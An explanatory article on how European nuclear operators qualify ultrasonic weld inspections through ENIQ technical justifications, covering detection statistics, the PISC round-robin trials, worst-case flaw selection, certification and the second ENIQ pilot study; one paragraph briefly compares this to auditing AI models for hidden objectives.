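# Qualifying inspection methods by technical justification when test specimens are scarce

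## Why a few test specimens cannot prove that an inspection works

Non-destructive testing (NDT) checks a part for flaws without damaging it. Engineers use it on aircraft and pipelines, and nuclear plant operators use it on the steel vessels and pipes that hold a reactor's hot, pressurised water. The manufacturer inspects these components before they enter service. The operator then inspects them at intervals for as long as the plant runs, which is called in-service inspection. An operator who finds no crack will normally keep the plant running, so it matters a good deal whether the inspection would have found a crack if there had been one.

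Qualification is an independent assessment that an inspection can do a stated job. It can cover the whole non-destructive testing (NDT) system, meaning the procedure, the equipment and the people. The obvious way to qualify an inspection is to count how many flaws the inspectors find in test pieces, which are specimens whose flaws the organisers know. But test pieces for thick reactor welds are scarce. European nuclear operators make up for the shortage with a technical justification, a written argument, backed by verifiable evidence, that the inspection will meet its stated objective.

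### What goes into the weld and what comes back

Most qualified inspections of reactor components use ultrasound. *European Methodology for Inspection Qualification* (2010), a guide for non-specialists from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), explains that ultrasound is very sensitive to flat flaws through the full thickness of the wall, and that fracture mechanics shows flat, crack-like flaws are the most likely to break a vessel.

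An inspector or a motorised scanner moves a probe across the steel, with a film of liquid in between to carry the sound. The probe sends in short pulses at a chosen angle, at a frequency of a few million cycles per second. Each pulse travels through the steel to the far wall unless it meets a flaw such as a crack, which reflects some of it back to the probe as an echo. The delay before the echo arrives gives the distance. The type of wave most often used at an angle travels through steel at about 3.2 millimetres per microsecond, so an echo after 50 microseconds has travelled 160 millimetres there and back, and comes from something 80 millimetres away along the beam.

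The strength of the echo is much less reliable. A smooth crack reflects sound much as a mirror reflects light, so if it leans the wrong way (tilt) or is turned away from the probe (skew), most of the sound misses the probe. An inspector can therefore miss a large crack because its echo is faint.

Inspectors cannot report every faint echo, because welds contain many small, harmless reflectors. Sullivan and Anderson (2014), in *Evaluation on the Feasibility of Using Ultrasonic Testing of Reactor Pressure Vessel Welds*, describe a very sensitive examination of 20 metres of weld in an unused reactor vessel, which found 2,500 indications. Of these, 982 lay where the stainless steel lining (the cladding) meets the vessel steel, and all but four of those measured less than 2 millimetres through the wall. Inspection procedures therefore set a cut-off, and the inspector reports an echo only if it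 exceeds a fixed percentage of the echo from a reference reflector, typically a drilled hole, at the same depth. The cut-off is written as "50% DAC" or "20% DAC", where DAC stands for distance amplitude correction. Raising it reduces the number of harmless reflectors reported and the number of false calls, where the inspector reports a flaw and there is none, but it also causes more flaws to be missed.

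When a flaw is smaller than the sound beam, older sizing methods tend to measure the beam and overstate the flaw. Sullivan and Anderson also describe the vessel for the American plant Beaver Valley 2, where ultrasonic testing after assembly showed large numbers of indications in one long weld seam. The whole seam was removed to a depth of about 10 centimetres. Metallurgists who cut up samples found that many of the strong echoes came from stacks of tiny voids whose reflections had added together, and the largest measured 2.5 millimetres through the wall. Overstating flaws costs money, but reporting a deep crack as a shallow one can leave a dangerous flaw in a running plant.

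### Twenty-nine flaws

The usual measure of an inspection is its probability of detection, the chance that it finds a flaw of a given kind and size. If that probability is 90% for some kind of crack, the chance of finding two out of two is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of finding 29 out of 29 is 0.9 to the power 29, or about 4.7%. At any lower detection rate, a perfect score is even less likely. So when an inspection finds 29 out of 29, either its detection rate is better than 90% or the result was due to luck that occurs less than one time in twenty. Statisticians express this as a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Finding 28 out of 28 falls just short of 95% confidence, because the chance of doing so at a 90% detection rate is 5.2%.

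The same calculation works for any other target rate. The number of flaws needed is the smallest n for which the target rate raised to the power n is below 5%.

| Detection rate to show, with 95% confidence | Flaws needed, all found | The same for five flaw types |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 70 |
| 90% | 29 | 145 |
| 95% | 59 | 295 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,495 |

These are the best cases, because they allow no misses. With one miss, the 90% claim needs 46 flaws. A good inspection can also easily fail the test, since one that truly finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding 29 out of 29. Finding ten out of ten supports only the claim that the detection rate is at least 74%, which few people would accept for a reactor vessel.

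The last column is needed because the claim covers only flaws like the ones in the trial. The 29 trials must be independent, so inspecting one crack 29 times is not enough. Detecting every upright crack in the middle of the wall is no evidence that the method can detect tilted cracks under the cladding. If there are five types of flaw and performance on one cannot be used to predict performance on another, each type needs its own 29 flaws, or 145 in all. If each type can also occur in three positions and at three tilts, there are 45 combinations, which require 1,305 flaws.

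An engineer can use fewer specimens by fitting a curve of detection probability against flaw size, so that results at one size count as evidence about nearby sizes. But the curve's shape is an assumption about how detection depends on flaw size, and someone has to justify it.

Real trials fall far short of these numbers. *From PISC to Risk Informed Inspection* (Crutzen, Lemaitre and Fabbri, 1997) says that a few flaws in blind test pieces, "e.g. 30", cannot rigorously demonstrate what a procedure is capable of. Although 30 is more than 29, dividing the flaws among five types leaves only six of each, and detecting all six supports a detection rate of only about 61%. The current edition of the European rules, ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026), also says that a statistical case for every possible flaw is not always practical because of the number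 of flaws it would take.

### Why nobody makes 1,305 flaws

An ideal test piece would match the plant component in shape, size and material, and would contain realistic flaws of precisely known dimensions. ENIQ's *Guidelines for the Design of Test Pieces and Conduct of Test Piece Trials* (2011) say this is unachievable in many situations. Large pieces take a long time to make, are expensive, and need special storage and handling. Putting controlled, representative flaws into them is very difficult and often impossible.

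A crack made deliberately in a test specimen may not be the intended size. When the US standards institute, NIST, examined how flaws were made for one set of weld trials, it judged the method unsatisfactory for controlling the dimensions of cracks. It considered the method reliable for slag inclusions (bits of trapped welding residue) if their size could be off by a factor of two. Cutting a specimen open may be the only way to establish what it contains, but this destroys the specimen.

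Specimens can be made more cheaply. ENIQ describes wood or plastic mock-ups of a component, with small flawed steel sections that fit into them, and artificial notches in place of real cracks. Another way to save money is to build only the worst-case defects, meaning the specified flaws that are hardest to detect or size, and to infer that an inspection that finds those will find the rest. Somebody still has to argue that the notch reflects sound as a crack would, or that the supposedly hardest flaw really is the hardest. ENIQ points out that the worst case for the same weld can differ between two vendors who use different probes.

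### The PISC trials

Before the mid-1970s there was little quantitative information about how well ultrasonic inspection worked on reactor components. In 1974 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre started the Programme for the Inspection of Steel Components (PISC) to gather some. PISC ran round-robin trials, in which teams inspected the same test pieces in turn and reported their findings to the Joint Research Centre. As referee, the Centre compared the reports with what the steel actually contained, often after cutting it up.

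The first round, PISC I, used thick welded plates and procedures based on the 1974 rules of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). Many countries had adopted Section XI, the ASME code for in-service inspection. Performance was somewhat poor, but the results were open to dispute because some of the flaws overlapped and there was a gap in the range of sizes. PISC II was an attempt to settle the dispute. Crutzen's *The major results of the PISCII Round Robin test* reports that 50 teams from 15 countries examined four large assemblies containing 120 flaws. The inspections took two and a half years and ended in September 1984.

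Much of the trouble with the standard procedure came from its high reporting cut-off. Teams following ASME-type procedures found more flaws, and correctly rejected more of those that the code did not allow, when they reported echoes down to 20% DAC instead of the usual industrial cut-off of 50%. Adding a 70-degree probe helped greatly with cracks near the surface, which matter most for the strength of the vessel. On one plate, a procedure with a 35% cut-off, 70-degree probes and a paired-probe technique had the same detection rate as one with a 10% cut-off.

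The kind of flaw also made a large difference. Smooth cracks with sharp edges, such as those caused by metal fatigue, were harder to detect than rough cracks or rounded flaws like slag and pores, and they are also the ones that threaten the vessel. The steel blocks that inspectors used to calibrate their equipment contained rounded flaws, so Crutzen concluded that doing well on a block did not show that a procedure would find a fatigue crack. The worst case in the exercise was a smooth crack at least 25 millimetres high and close to the cladding, which teams were liable to report as smaller than it was.

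"Special" procedures, which combined standard and advanced techniques, came close to perfect detection. With a safety allowance of only 3 to 6 millimetres added to every reported size, they rejected every flaw that they should have. No allowance could do this for the ASME-type procedures, because they missed some of those flaws entirely. Most of the special procedures needed several weeks of data handling by highly qualified staff, although one team that did routine plant inspections scanned an assembly in under an hour and still got good results.

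PISC II did not fully reproduce plant conditions. The teams worked mostly in laboratories, more of them scanned by hand than the organisers had expected, and most of the flaws were artificial. However, Crutzen reported that the artificial smooth cracks gave echoes similar enough to those of real fatigue cracks to be a good basis for testing.

Researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory later analysed the data with more formal statistics. Their database held about 429 inspections by 45 teams, and Sullivan and Anderson report that differences between teams were a large factor in both detection and sizing. American teams were no better or worse than others using similar procedures. The variation between teams weakens the arithmetic above, because 29 hits by one team are mostly evidence about that team. *Evaluation of the Sizing Results of 12 Flaws of the Full Scale Vessel Installation*,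 which covers a related PISC exercise, similarly attributes a large part of the sizing errors to human factors or the limits of the scanners rather than to the ultrasonic methods themselves.

Inspectors had similar trouble in trials elsewhere. In a piping round robin sponsored by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), seven field teams reported crack depths that had little correlation with the true depths. In a later NRC study of welds joining dissimilar metals, team performance again varied widely, and no technique could measure flaw depth as accurately as the ASME code required.

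However, it would be unfair to judge today's inspections by PISC II. Nuclear Engineering International reported that in a blind trial about a decade later, 14 of 17 teams detected every flaw, and results were generally better than in the comparable PISC II work. Procedures had improved, partly because of PISC. The general difficulty remains, since we know how those 17 teams performed only because somebody made the test pieces and ran the trial.

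### From prescribed procedures to a written argument

Before the PISC results, codes mostly prescribed which technique inspectors should use and how. Crutzen and colleagues complained that this kept out better techniques, because a vendor had to convince the regulator that a new method was at least as good as the old one. If the prescribed procedure could miss important flaws, it made more sense to set a required level of performance and let vendors show that they could reach it.

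Countries took up the idea in different ways. Britain opened an Inspection Validation Centre at Risley in 1982, in anticipation of the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. The American code added Appendix VIII in 1989–90, which requires inspectors to demonstrate their performance on test pieces. According to the Pacific Northwest analysis, only PISC II teams with special techniques for the region near the cladding would have had a high chance of passing such a detection test, and the sizing techniques of the time would have failed.

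European operators and regulators wanted an approach that relied less on test pieces, because trials on the scale of PISC were expensive. The third phase, PISC III, cost some 30 million ECU (the forerunner of the euro) over six years, mainly funded by the nuclear industry. Its working group on codes and standards drafted a common European methodology. A new network, which had begun in 1992 as the European Bureau of Inspection Validation and became ENIQ a year later, took over the draft. ENIQ's steering committee approved the first edition of the methodology on 15 March 1995, and the fifth appeared in April 2026.

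The 1995 document distinguished open practical trials, in which the inspectors know what flaws the test piece contains, from blind ones, in which they do not. An open trial cannot measure a detection rate because the inspectors already know where to look. When the NRC ran open tests as part of an international programme on new inspection techniques, it did not analyse detection and studied only the sizing results and the recorded signals.

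ENIQ nevertheless prefers open trials for procedures and equipment. In an open trial, inspectors must explain their results in full to the qualification body (the independent panel or organisation that assesses the evidence and issues the certificate), and their explanation can reveal whether they found a flaw through sound technique or luck. Blind trials are used mainly to test whether inspectors can get the right answer unaided. Once people learn where the flaws in a test piece are, it can no longer be used for blind trials, though it can still be used for open ones. France does not use blind trials for personnel and relies on the vendor to attest that its inspectors have the right training and qualifications.

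ENIQ expects the technical justification to show that the inspection would have performed as well on any other flaw in the specification as it did on the flaws in the test pieces, using evidence that ranges from physics to field experience. This reasoning takes the place of some of the 1,305 missing flaws, so the strength of the qualification depends on how sound the reasoning is.

People who audit AI models also have few test specimens. Researchers can test whether an audit method uncovers a hidden objective or behaviour by trying it on models deliberately trained to have one, but a handful of these is a small sample of what might go wrong in a model that nobody has tampered with. Could an AI audit method be qualified as a reactor inspection is, by a few trials and a written argument for why the results should carry over?

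## How the European nuclear methodology builds and judges a technical justification

A technical justification is an argument for one specific claim about an inspection. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Technical Justifications* (2010), the second edition of the network's Recommended Practice 2 (a third followed in 2018), gives an example. A vendor claims that an ultrasonic procedure will reliably find all circumferential fatigue cracks more than 5 mm high and 15 mm long in austenitic stainless steel pipes. The claim covers cracks tilted up to 5 degrees from the through-wall direction, in pipes 100 to 200 mm in diameter with walls 20 to 60 mm thick. The grains in austenitic steel can be coarse enough to scatter and bend ultrasound, especially in welds and castings.

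ENIQ states this claim without developing it. The steps below are ENIQ's, but the pipe calculations, the extra details about the pipe and the choice of trials are only illustrative, and much simpler than they would be in a real justification.

### Pinning down the claim

Qualification begins with the input information, which the plant operator supplies. Under the fifth edition of ENIQ's methodology (April 2026), this should include a full description of the component and of the flaws (their type, size, position, orientation and surface character), the required performance, and any limits on time or access.

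By this standard the pipe claim is incomplete. A 60 mm wall cannot fit in a pipe with an outside diameter of 100 mm, whose radius is only 50 mm, so the operator must either mean the inside diameter or exclude some combinations of diameter and wall thickness. If the operator means the inside diameter, the outside diameter ranges from 140 to 320 mm. The operator also needs to specify limits on skew and roughness, where in the wall the cracks start, whether a weld is in the way, and a figure for "reliably". For this illustration, we assume the cracks start at the inside surface, on either side of a weld, with no skew, and that inspectors can scan from only one side of the weld because a valve blocks the other.

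ENIQ's position is that an inspection cannot be qualified unless the operator can specify the type and position of the flaws. Sometimes inspectors have already found a certain kind of crack in one component and expect it in others like it. In other cases, which could include the pipe, nobody has found such a crack, but engineers postulate it from experience with similar components. But some inspections are purely precautionary, or happen only because a code requires them, with no known flaw and no damage process that would suggest one.

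The 5 mm figure would come from a code or from specialists in metallurgy and fracture mechanics. Qualification does not cover their calculations, and the qualification body receives only the result. If they are wrong and a 3 mm crack can break the pipe, the inspection could pass qualification and still leave the plant in danger.

### How much assurance, and who judges it

The operator also sets a qualification level, a number that reflects how much assurance it needs. ENIQ's *Qualification Levels and Approaches* (2025) suggests that three levels is a practical number. The level depends mainly on the component's safety significance and on how much the plant relies on the inspection, rather than on water chemistry, maintenance or monitoring, to keep the component sound. Uncertainty about how fast cracks grow, or a record of failures in similar plants, can also affect the level. ENIQ gives no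 formula for combining these factors and asks for informed judgement. A component that is very unlikely to fail may still need a high level if the consequences of failure are severe enough.

The qualification body takes no part in this decision, because the operator and the regulator are responsible for plant safety. It decides what evidence will satisfy the level. The lowest level requires a short statement of capability based on existing evidence, and the highest requires a detailed technical justification with open and blind trials on full-scale test pieces. Below the highest level, flat plates with machined notches or drilled holes may be enough, particularly if the justification can relate the results to the real component.

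The lower tiers exist partly to save money. ENIQ's *Guidance on Inspection Qualifications of Non-Nuclear Island Components* (2025) says that other industries have rarely used the methodology because of its perceived cost and timescale. As a counterexample, it cites the Czech Research Centre Řež, which used the methodology to qualify five non-destructive inspections and one diagnostic method for fossil-fuel power plants.

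A qualification body is either an independent outside organisation, a permanent and independent unit inside the operator's company, or a panel that the operator sets up for a single qualification. Higher levels generally call for more independence. If the body must be independent but belongs to the operator's company, ENIQ requires a quality system that guarantees its independence from commercial and operational considerations. If the pipe in the example carries reactor coolant and the inspection is the main protection against a break, the operator would probably choose the highest level and an outside body.

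### What the written argument contains

Either the vendor or the operator writes the inspection procedure and the technical justification, but the operator has the ultimate responsibility for both. ENIQ's methodology gives the technical justification four purposes:

- to make up for the small number of test flaws by bringing together all the other evidence that the inspection can do its job
- to extend the trial results to the specified flaws that nobody made
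- to give the qualification body a sound basis for designing efficient trials
- to justify the choice of essential parameters and the range in which each may vary

Admissible evidence includes physical reasoning, mathematical models, laboratory studies, measurements on practice pieces, earlier qualifications, round-robin trials such as PISC, the manufacturer's description of the equipment, and the training required of inspectors. There is no fixed rule for how to combine them. Experience from real plants can become the most important source if there are enough similar components, but ENIQ wants it checked, if necessary by cutting components open, so that it does not simply repeat experts' impressions.

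Each kind of evidence in a technical justification has a different use. Physical reasoning explains why a probe at a certain angle should get an echo from a certain crack. ENIQ cautions that such explanations may be plausible but need supporting evidence from elsewhere in the document. A model can quantify the echo if someone has validated it against experiment. A parametric study varies one thing at a time on small, simple blocks, for example to see how much a crack's roughness changes its echo. Engineers can then allow for that effect in the main trial results, so the trials do not have to test it separately.

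Recommended Practice 2 gives a technical justification a standard layout, from the input information to the conclusions. ENIQ asks writers to keep the section numbers even where a section does not apply. Writers can rarely work through the sections in order, because questions about the flaws or weaknesses in the procedure come up and have to be resolved along the way. ENIQ therefore recommends starting early, while the procedure can still change. It also advises writers to concentrate on what is new or difficult about the inspection and to leave out long analyses of minor points.

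### Sorting the parameters

An influential parameter is anything about the component, the flaws, the equipment or the procedure that might affect the inspection result. The essential parameters are the few that affect it significantly. Recommended Practice 2 divides the essential parameters of the equipment and procedure into two sets. Set 1 parameters strongly affect the result and need detailed treatment. Set 2 parameters matter only if they differ a lot from their specified values, so a brief comment and a regular calibration check may be enough.

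For the pipe, the list might begin like this:

| Parameter | Value for the pipe | Origin of the value | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack size | Over 5 mm high and 15 mm long | ENIQ's claim | Calculate which sizes are hardest |
| Tilt | Up to 5° either way | ENIQ's claim | Calculate the effect on the echo |
| Wall thickness | 20–60 mm | ENIQ's claim | Calculate the effect of distance |
| Inside diameter | 100–200 mm | ENIQ's range; "inside" is an assumption | Check how the probe sits on the curve |
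| Crack surface | Smooth or rough, open or tightly closed | Illustration | Measure on small blocks |
| Access | One side of the weld | Illustration | Trials on welded pipe |
| Beam angle | 45° | Illustration | Set 1: justify a range |
| Frequency | 2 million cycles per second | Illustration | Set 1: weigh sensitivity against grain noise |
| Reporting cut-off | 20% DAC | Illustration | Set 1: show a margin above it |
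| Accuracy of the instrument's time scale | Within a stated tolerance | Illustration | Set 2: calibration check |

The choice of beam angle is an example of detailed treatment. An upright crack at the inside surface forms a right-angled corner with that surface, and the corner reflects sound back towards its source. A beam that enters the steel at 45 degrees to the perpendicular meets the crack face at the same angle, or at 40 to 50 degrees once we allow for tilt. This is a good angle for these cracks. A 60-degree beam is a poor choice because it would meet an upright crack at 30 degrees to the perpendicular, and below about 33 degrees much of the wave turns into another type of wave and leaves in a different direction.

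If the writer can justify any beam angle from 43 to 50 degrees, ENIQ recommends stating that range as well as the 45 degrees the procedure prescribes. A later change to a 48-degree probe would then stay within what the qualification body has already accepted, and the vendor might avoid a new qualification. Analysing the full range costs more at the start, so qualifying a single set-up may be cheaper for a one-off inspection.

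Inspectors also need to know these limits. ENIQ's *Strategy and Recommended Contents for Inspection Procedures* (Recommended Practice 12, 2026) suggests a table of the essential parameters that the procedure controls, with the nominal value and tolerance of each. Inspectors fill in the measured values at the start and end of the inspection, and the inspection leader signs the table. ENIQ also wants exact instructions, such as the name of the set-up file to load, because "load the appropriate setup file" leaves the inspector to decide which one to use. If inspectors cannot follow the procedure as written, they should stop until someone has resolved the problem.

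### Finding the hardest cracks

For the pipe, two crack heights, three tilts, three wall thicknesses, three diameters and two surface textures give 108 combinations, or 3,132 flaws at 29 per combination. The writer therefore looks for the worst-case defects, as ENIQ's *Guidelines for the Design of Test Pieces* (2011) recommend, but it is difficult to work out which cracks those are.

If the crack tilts by 5 degrees, the corner is no longer square, and the reflected beam returns at 10 degrees to its incoming path. In a 20 mm wall, a 45-degree beam travels about 28 mm to reach the corner, so the centre of the returning beam misses the probe by about 5 mm. In a 60 mm wall, it travels about 85 mm and misses by 15 mm. Because the beam spreads, some sound will still reach the probe, but the echo will be weaker. A crack at the maximum tilt in the thickest wall is therefore a strong candidate for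 the worst case.

A larger crack may be harder to detect than the smallest one. A 5 mm crack reflects less sound than a 15 mm crack because it has less surface. But the larger a smooth reflector is compared with the wavelength, here 1.6 mm, the narrower the beam it reflects, so more of the sound from a tall, smooth, tilted crack could miss the probe. PISC II had already found that a large smooth crack could be the worst case. Echoes from different parts of a crack can also partly cancel out, so the hardest height might be in the middle of the range. The writer needs a model or measurements to determine which height is hardest.

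The diameter also matters, because a flat probe 20 mm wide does not sit flush on a curved pipe. On a pipe with an outside diameter of 140 mm, the gap at each edge of the probe is about 0.7 mm, compared with 0.3 mm on a 320 mm pipe. But the 140 mm pipe has the thinnest wall, since a pipe with a 60 mm wall must be at least 220 mm across. No single test piece therefore covers both the worst contact and the worst distance.

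All of this assumes that sound travels in straight lines. To reach a crack beyond the weld, however, it has to pass through weld metal whose coarse grains bend and scatter it. Geometry cannot account for this effect. ENIQ notes that validated models are less widely available for austenitic welds and that the justification may have to rely more on test pieces. Geometry also cannot account for compressive stress on a flaw, which ENIQ lists among the things that may need investigation because a crack that is squeezed shut can let sound through.

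### From a few cracks to all of them

For the pipe, the qualification body might ask for the following open trial. The specimen makers put four cracks in a pipe with a 60 mm wall, one small and one tall at each extreme of tilt, and two small cracks in the smallest pipe, again one at each extreme. They add four upright cracks because these are more likely to occur in service, and leave lengths of weld flaw-free to check for false calls. Some cracks of each kind lie beyond the weld. The makers use the plant's welding procedure. Before the trial, the vendor compares notches, real fatigue cracks and closed cracks on small blocks. The claim covers only detection, so no sizing trial is needed.

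That makes ten cracks, and even detecting all ten in a blind trial would support a detection rate of only 74%. The written argument therefore has to justify the difference between 74% and the rate that "reliably" requires. First, the echoes from the test cracks were well above the reporting cut-off, say twice as strong. Second, calculation and small-scale measurements show that every other crack in the specification gives an echo at least as strong as the weakest of these, or weaker by less than the margin. Third, noise from the grains in the plant's own welds is no worse than in the test pieces. If all three hold, the echo from every specified crack should exceed the cut-off. ENIQ adds that the chance of detection is likely to be higher if several probes each detect even the worst case.

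The second step is the most likely to go wrong. ENIQ warns that the worst-case analysis strongly influences the design of the test pieces and therefore the outcome of the trial. Test pieces take so long to make that the qualification body may order them before the vendor has settled the inspection details. If the vendor then changes the probe, the test pieces may no longer contain the hardest crack for the new probe.

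Vendors may also tune their settings to the flaws in the open-trial pieces. This would make the inspection better at finding those flaws but possibly worse at finding others, which would defeat the purpose of choosing the worst cases. ENIQ therefore advises against using worst-case defects alone and recommends including examples of most of the flaws in the specification. It also advises against crowding many flaws into one specimen to save money, because real flaws are sparse and a specimen with one every few centimetres does not test inspectors under realistic conditions.

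The open trial covers only the procedure and equipment. ENIQ recommends separately qualifying the people who interpret the signals, so that any weakness can be traced either to them or to the procedure and equipment. Inspectors can qualify through a national certification scheme, an examination, a blind trial or a combination of these. A blind trial for the data analysts would be sensible for the pipe, where a crack beyond the weld may be hard to tell from grain noise.

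### Carbon steel pipes and cast stainless steel

Some inspections need no trials. ENIQ gives the example of using standard pulse-echo ultrasound to find flaws in butt-welded carbon steel pipes (pipes joined end to end), which may be "entirely justifiable" by a technical justification. Carbon steel usually has fine grains, so sound travels through it in a nearly straight line and at nearly the same speed in every direction. Geometry like that used above can therefore predict fairly well what the probe will receive, and many models and earlier results are available.

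At the other extreme, ENIQ expects extensive practical demonstration for stress-corrosion cracks in the welds that join small stainless steel nozzles to cast austenitic pipework. These cracks grow where metal is under tension in a corrosive environment, and they often branch, so they do not reflect sound as a flat surface would. The surrounding metal also scatters and bends the sound in a way that depends on exactly how the component was fabricated. A good result on one weld is therefore weak evidence about another, and sometimes the operator does not know the grain structure of the weld in the plant.

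The fatigue cracks in the example need different evidence depending on which side of the weld they are on. Sound reaches cracks on the near side through the pipe wall alone, so the justification for them could rely mostly on argument. Cracks on the far side need trials, even though they may have the same size and tilt.

The importance of the component also matters. Qualification can rely mainly on argument even when the component is highly significant to safety, but ENIQ says that the argument must then be very rigorous. If the component's failure would only cost money, a qualification body can accept more argument and fewer trials.

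### The certificate

The qualification body keeps all the evidence in a file called the qualification dossier. It should contain at least the input information, the technical justification, the qualification plan, and the conclusions with the reasons for them. If the evidence is good enough, the body issues a certificate that identifies the procedure or equipment and the criteria the body applied. The certificate does not itself authorize use of the inspection. Where the law requires qualification, the regulator still has to approve the inspection and treats the certificate as supporting evidence.

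A certificate can cover less than the operator asked for. If the trial on the pipe showed that the procedure could not reliably find tilted cracks beyond the weld, the certificate could exclude them. ENIQ gives the example of an inspection that meets the requirements for detection but not for sizing. The parties can instead agree to relax the requirements. This is reasonable if the original requirement was stricter than safety demanded, but it could turn a failure into a pass. The operator is responsible for taking into account any limitation stated in the certificate, for instance by assuming that the pipe might contain a crack that the inspection cannot find.

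ENIQ argues that qualifying most aspects of an inspection is generally better than qualifying none. If the justification has a gap, the qualification body can ask for more trials, or decide that the gap is unimportant and issue the certificate with a caveat.

Certificates for procedures and equipment can remain valid indefinitely, as long as the procedure, the equipment and any mandatory code stay the same. Personnel certificates expire. An inspector can renew one by documenting continued satisfactory work on the qualified inspection, but must eventually take the qualification again. This makes sense because someone who has not analysed a crack signal for several years may have lost the skill.

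ENIQ's *Study on Maintenance of Inspection Qualifications pending Changes of Input Data* (2024) surveyed 16 jurisdictions. In 12 of them, a procedure certificate does not expire unless something changes. The other four set a fixed validity or a review after two to five years. A scheduled review helps because it gives someone a reason to re-examine the old argument in light of new knowledge about cracks, even when the procedure and equipment have not changed.

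### When something changes

The certificate names a particular revision of the procedure. Under Recommended Practice 12, any change that may affect an essential parameter or the outcome of the qualification has to go back to the qualification body for reassessment and a new certificate. Editorial changes may not need this, but ENIQ highly recommends reporting them too so that the qualification body can judge whether they are really minor, since even a change of layout can make a procedure harder to follow.

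If the input information changes, someone has to compare the new essential parameters with the old ones. The operator of the example pipe might want to include pipes with an inside diameter of 220 mm. Larger pipes have flatter surfaces, so the probe sits better on them, and a short supplementary justification would probably be enough. But if a crack found elsewhere suggested that tilts of 8 degrees were possible, the returning beam would be 16 degrees off its path. It would miss the probe by about 24 mm in the thickest wall, compared with 15 mm in the previous worst case, so the vendor would need new calculations and probably new test cracks. A change from fatigue cracks to stress-corrosion cracks would undermine most of the original argument, because the beam would reflect from a different kind of surface.

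When a vendor replaces one instrument with another, it can argue that the new one is at least as good on every essential parameter, test both instruments on the same specimen, or combine these approaches. ENIQ expects reasoning alone to be enough for small improvements, but usually not for a switch to another manufacturer's system.

Requalification practice also varies. In ENIQ's survey, 10 of the 16 jurisdictions required a full review, and six had a graduated process. Half did not let operators keep using a certificate after the supporting information had changed, and the other half might allow it after review and approval.

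### The reliance on expert judgement

The main objection to this method is that it depends too much on expert opinion. ENIQ partly concedes this in Recommended Practice 2, which says that the approach unavoidably means "greater reliance is placed on the expert judgement" of those who write the justification and those who assess it.

In the pipe example, somebody has to decide which parameters belong on the list, which cracks are hardest, and whether a notch is a fair substitute for a crack. If an important parameter is missing from the list, none of the later calculations will include it. The writer usually works for the vendor or the operator, both of whom want the certificate. The qualification body may evaluate the results statistically or simply use its judgment. The rules also come from the industry. ENIQ is part of the Sustainable Nuclear Energy Technology Platform (SNETP), and according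 to SNETP's *Technical Area 8 European Network for Inspection and Qualification*, a steering committee made up mainly of representatives of European utilities approves all ENIQ documents.

ENIQ sets requirements that make the judgements easier to check. Writers must not rely on assertions that nobody can verify, must state the inspection's weaknesses openly, and may cite only references that the qualification body can obtain. Where they do not know something about the plant, they should, if possible, show that the conclusion holds across the plausible values. The qualification body is independent, at least for the more important inspections, and can demand trials wherever the argument is weak. In an open trial, it can ask the inspection team to explain its results before telling the team where the flaws are, which makes it harder for the team to fit its explanation to the flaw locations.

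The procedure must also describe every decision that leads from the signals to the final result. ENIQ considers a procedure unsuitable for qualification if it leaves out some of these decisions, because the result could then depend too much on one expert's experience. This requirement moves some judgement from the analyst, who works under time pressure at the plant, to people who decide in advance and in writing, where others can challenge their decisions.

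These safeguards should work well against faulty reasoning. A second expert who reads that the smallest crack is the hardest to find can ask about tall, smooth ones. The safeguards are weaker against problems that neither expert has thought of. Vendors, operators and qualification bodies draw on people with similar training, who in Europe meet in the same network, so they may well overlook the same things. A trial on a real crack in a real weld can expose a mistake that nobody anticipated, but only if the test piece contains the relevant feature, and the same experts' worst-case analysis largely determines what goes into it. This is a good reason to follow ENIQ's advice and include a range of flaws besides the worst cases, even though it makes the trial more expensive.

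Relying on trials alone would still require judgement, because somebody would have to choose which ten cracks to make. Without a technical justification, nobody would have to explain in writing why those ten can represent the rest, so the qualification body would have less to check.

ENIQ also requires an analysis of the consequences and an update of the dossier if experience at the plant contradicts the evidence from the qualification. But an inspection that misses a crack leaves no record of the miss, so the contradiction may go unnoticed until a pipe leaks, a better inspection finds the crack, or somebody cuts the pipe open.

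## The ENIQ pilot studies: a justification compared with a real test block

ENIQ has run two pilot studies to test its methodology in practice. For the second, it wrote a technical justification that predicted whether an ultrasonic inspection would detect specified flaws in a reactor weld. The prediction relied partly on computer models of the echoes. ENIQ also had a test block made with those flaws in it. Inspectors examined the block in 2002, 2004 and 2005, and metallurgists then cut out three of the flaws to see what they were actually like.

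### Why ENIQ needed a second study

The first study used welds in austenitic steel pipes and produced its final report in December 1999. SNETP's *ENIQ reports* lists a justification written before the trials, a simulated in-service inspection and a catalogue of the flaws as found by cutting the specimens open.

*Ultrasonic Inspection Results Obtained in the ENIQ 2nd Pilot Study* (ENIQ, 2007) describes the first pilot study as successful but unable to fully explore the use of technical justifications. Models at the time tended to work only for isotropic materials, in which sound travels the same way in all directions. They did not cover austenitic welds, so engineers usually had to assess those with test pieces of the same grain structure.

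ENIQ therefore chose ferritic steel, the ordinary fine-grained steel of a reactor vessel, for the second study. It wanted to make as much use as possible of the justification so that fewer trials on full-scale components would be needed.

### Assembly 21

The test block, known as assembly 21, copied part of a boiling water reactor. It had a nozzle (the thick connection through which a pipe enters the vessel) welded into a piece of vessel wall about 160 mm thick. The circular weld was 700 mm across, so it was about 2.2 metres long. The inspection covered the inner third of the wall's thickness.

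The makers planted 17 flaws, all running along the weld. They cut 12 by spark erosion, which removes metal with electrical discharges from a shaped electrode, and gave them very sharp tips to imitate cracks. They made the other five by fixing small steel plates to the face of the weld joint, leaving a narrow gap where the weld metal should have fused.

Only 11 of the flaws existed at the first inspection in 2002, before the block was clad. Six were notches open to the surface (flaws 1 and 8 to 12), which the cladding later covered, so they imitated cracks growing from underneath it. The other five were the unfused gaps (flaws 13 to 17). The makers cut the remaining six flaws (2 to 7) after cladding the block.

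According to the justification, the largest acceptable flaw was 30 mm long and 15 mm high. To allow for measurement error, the inspection had to detect a smaller flaw, 20 mm long and 10 mm high, with high confidence. The tolerances were ±25 mm on length and ±5 mm on height. The allowance is enough for height, because a 10 mm flaw overstated by 5 mm would measure 15 mm, but not for length, because a 20 mm flaw overstated by 25 mm would measure 45 mm.

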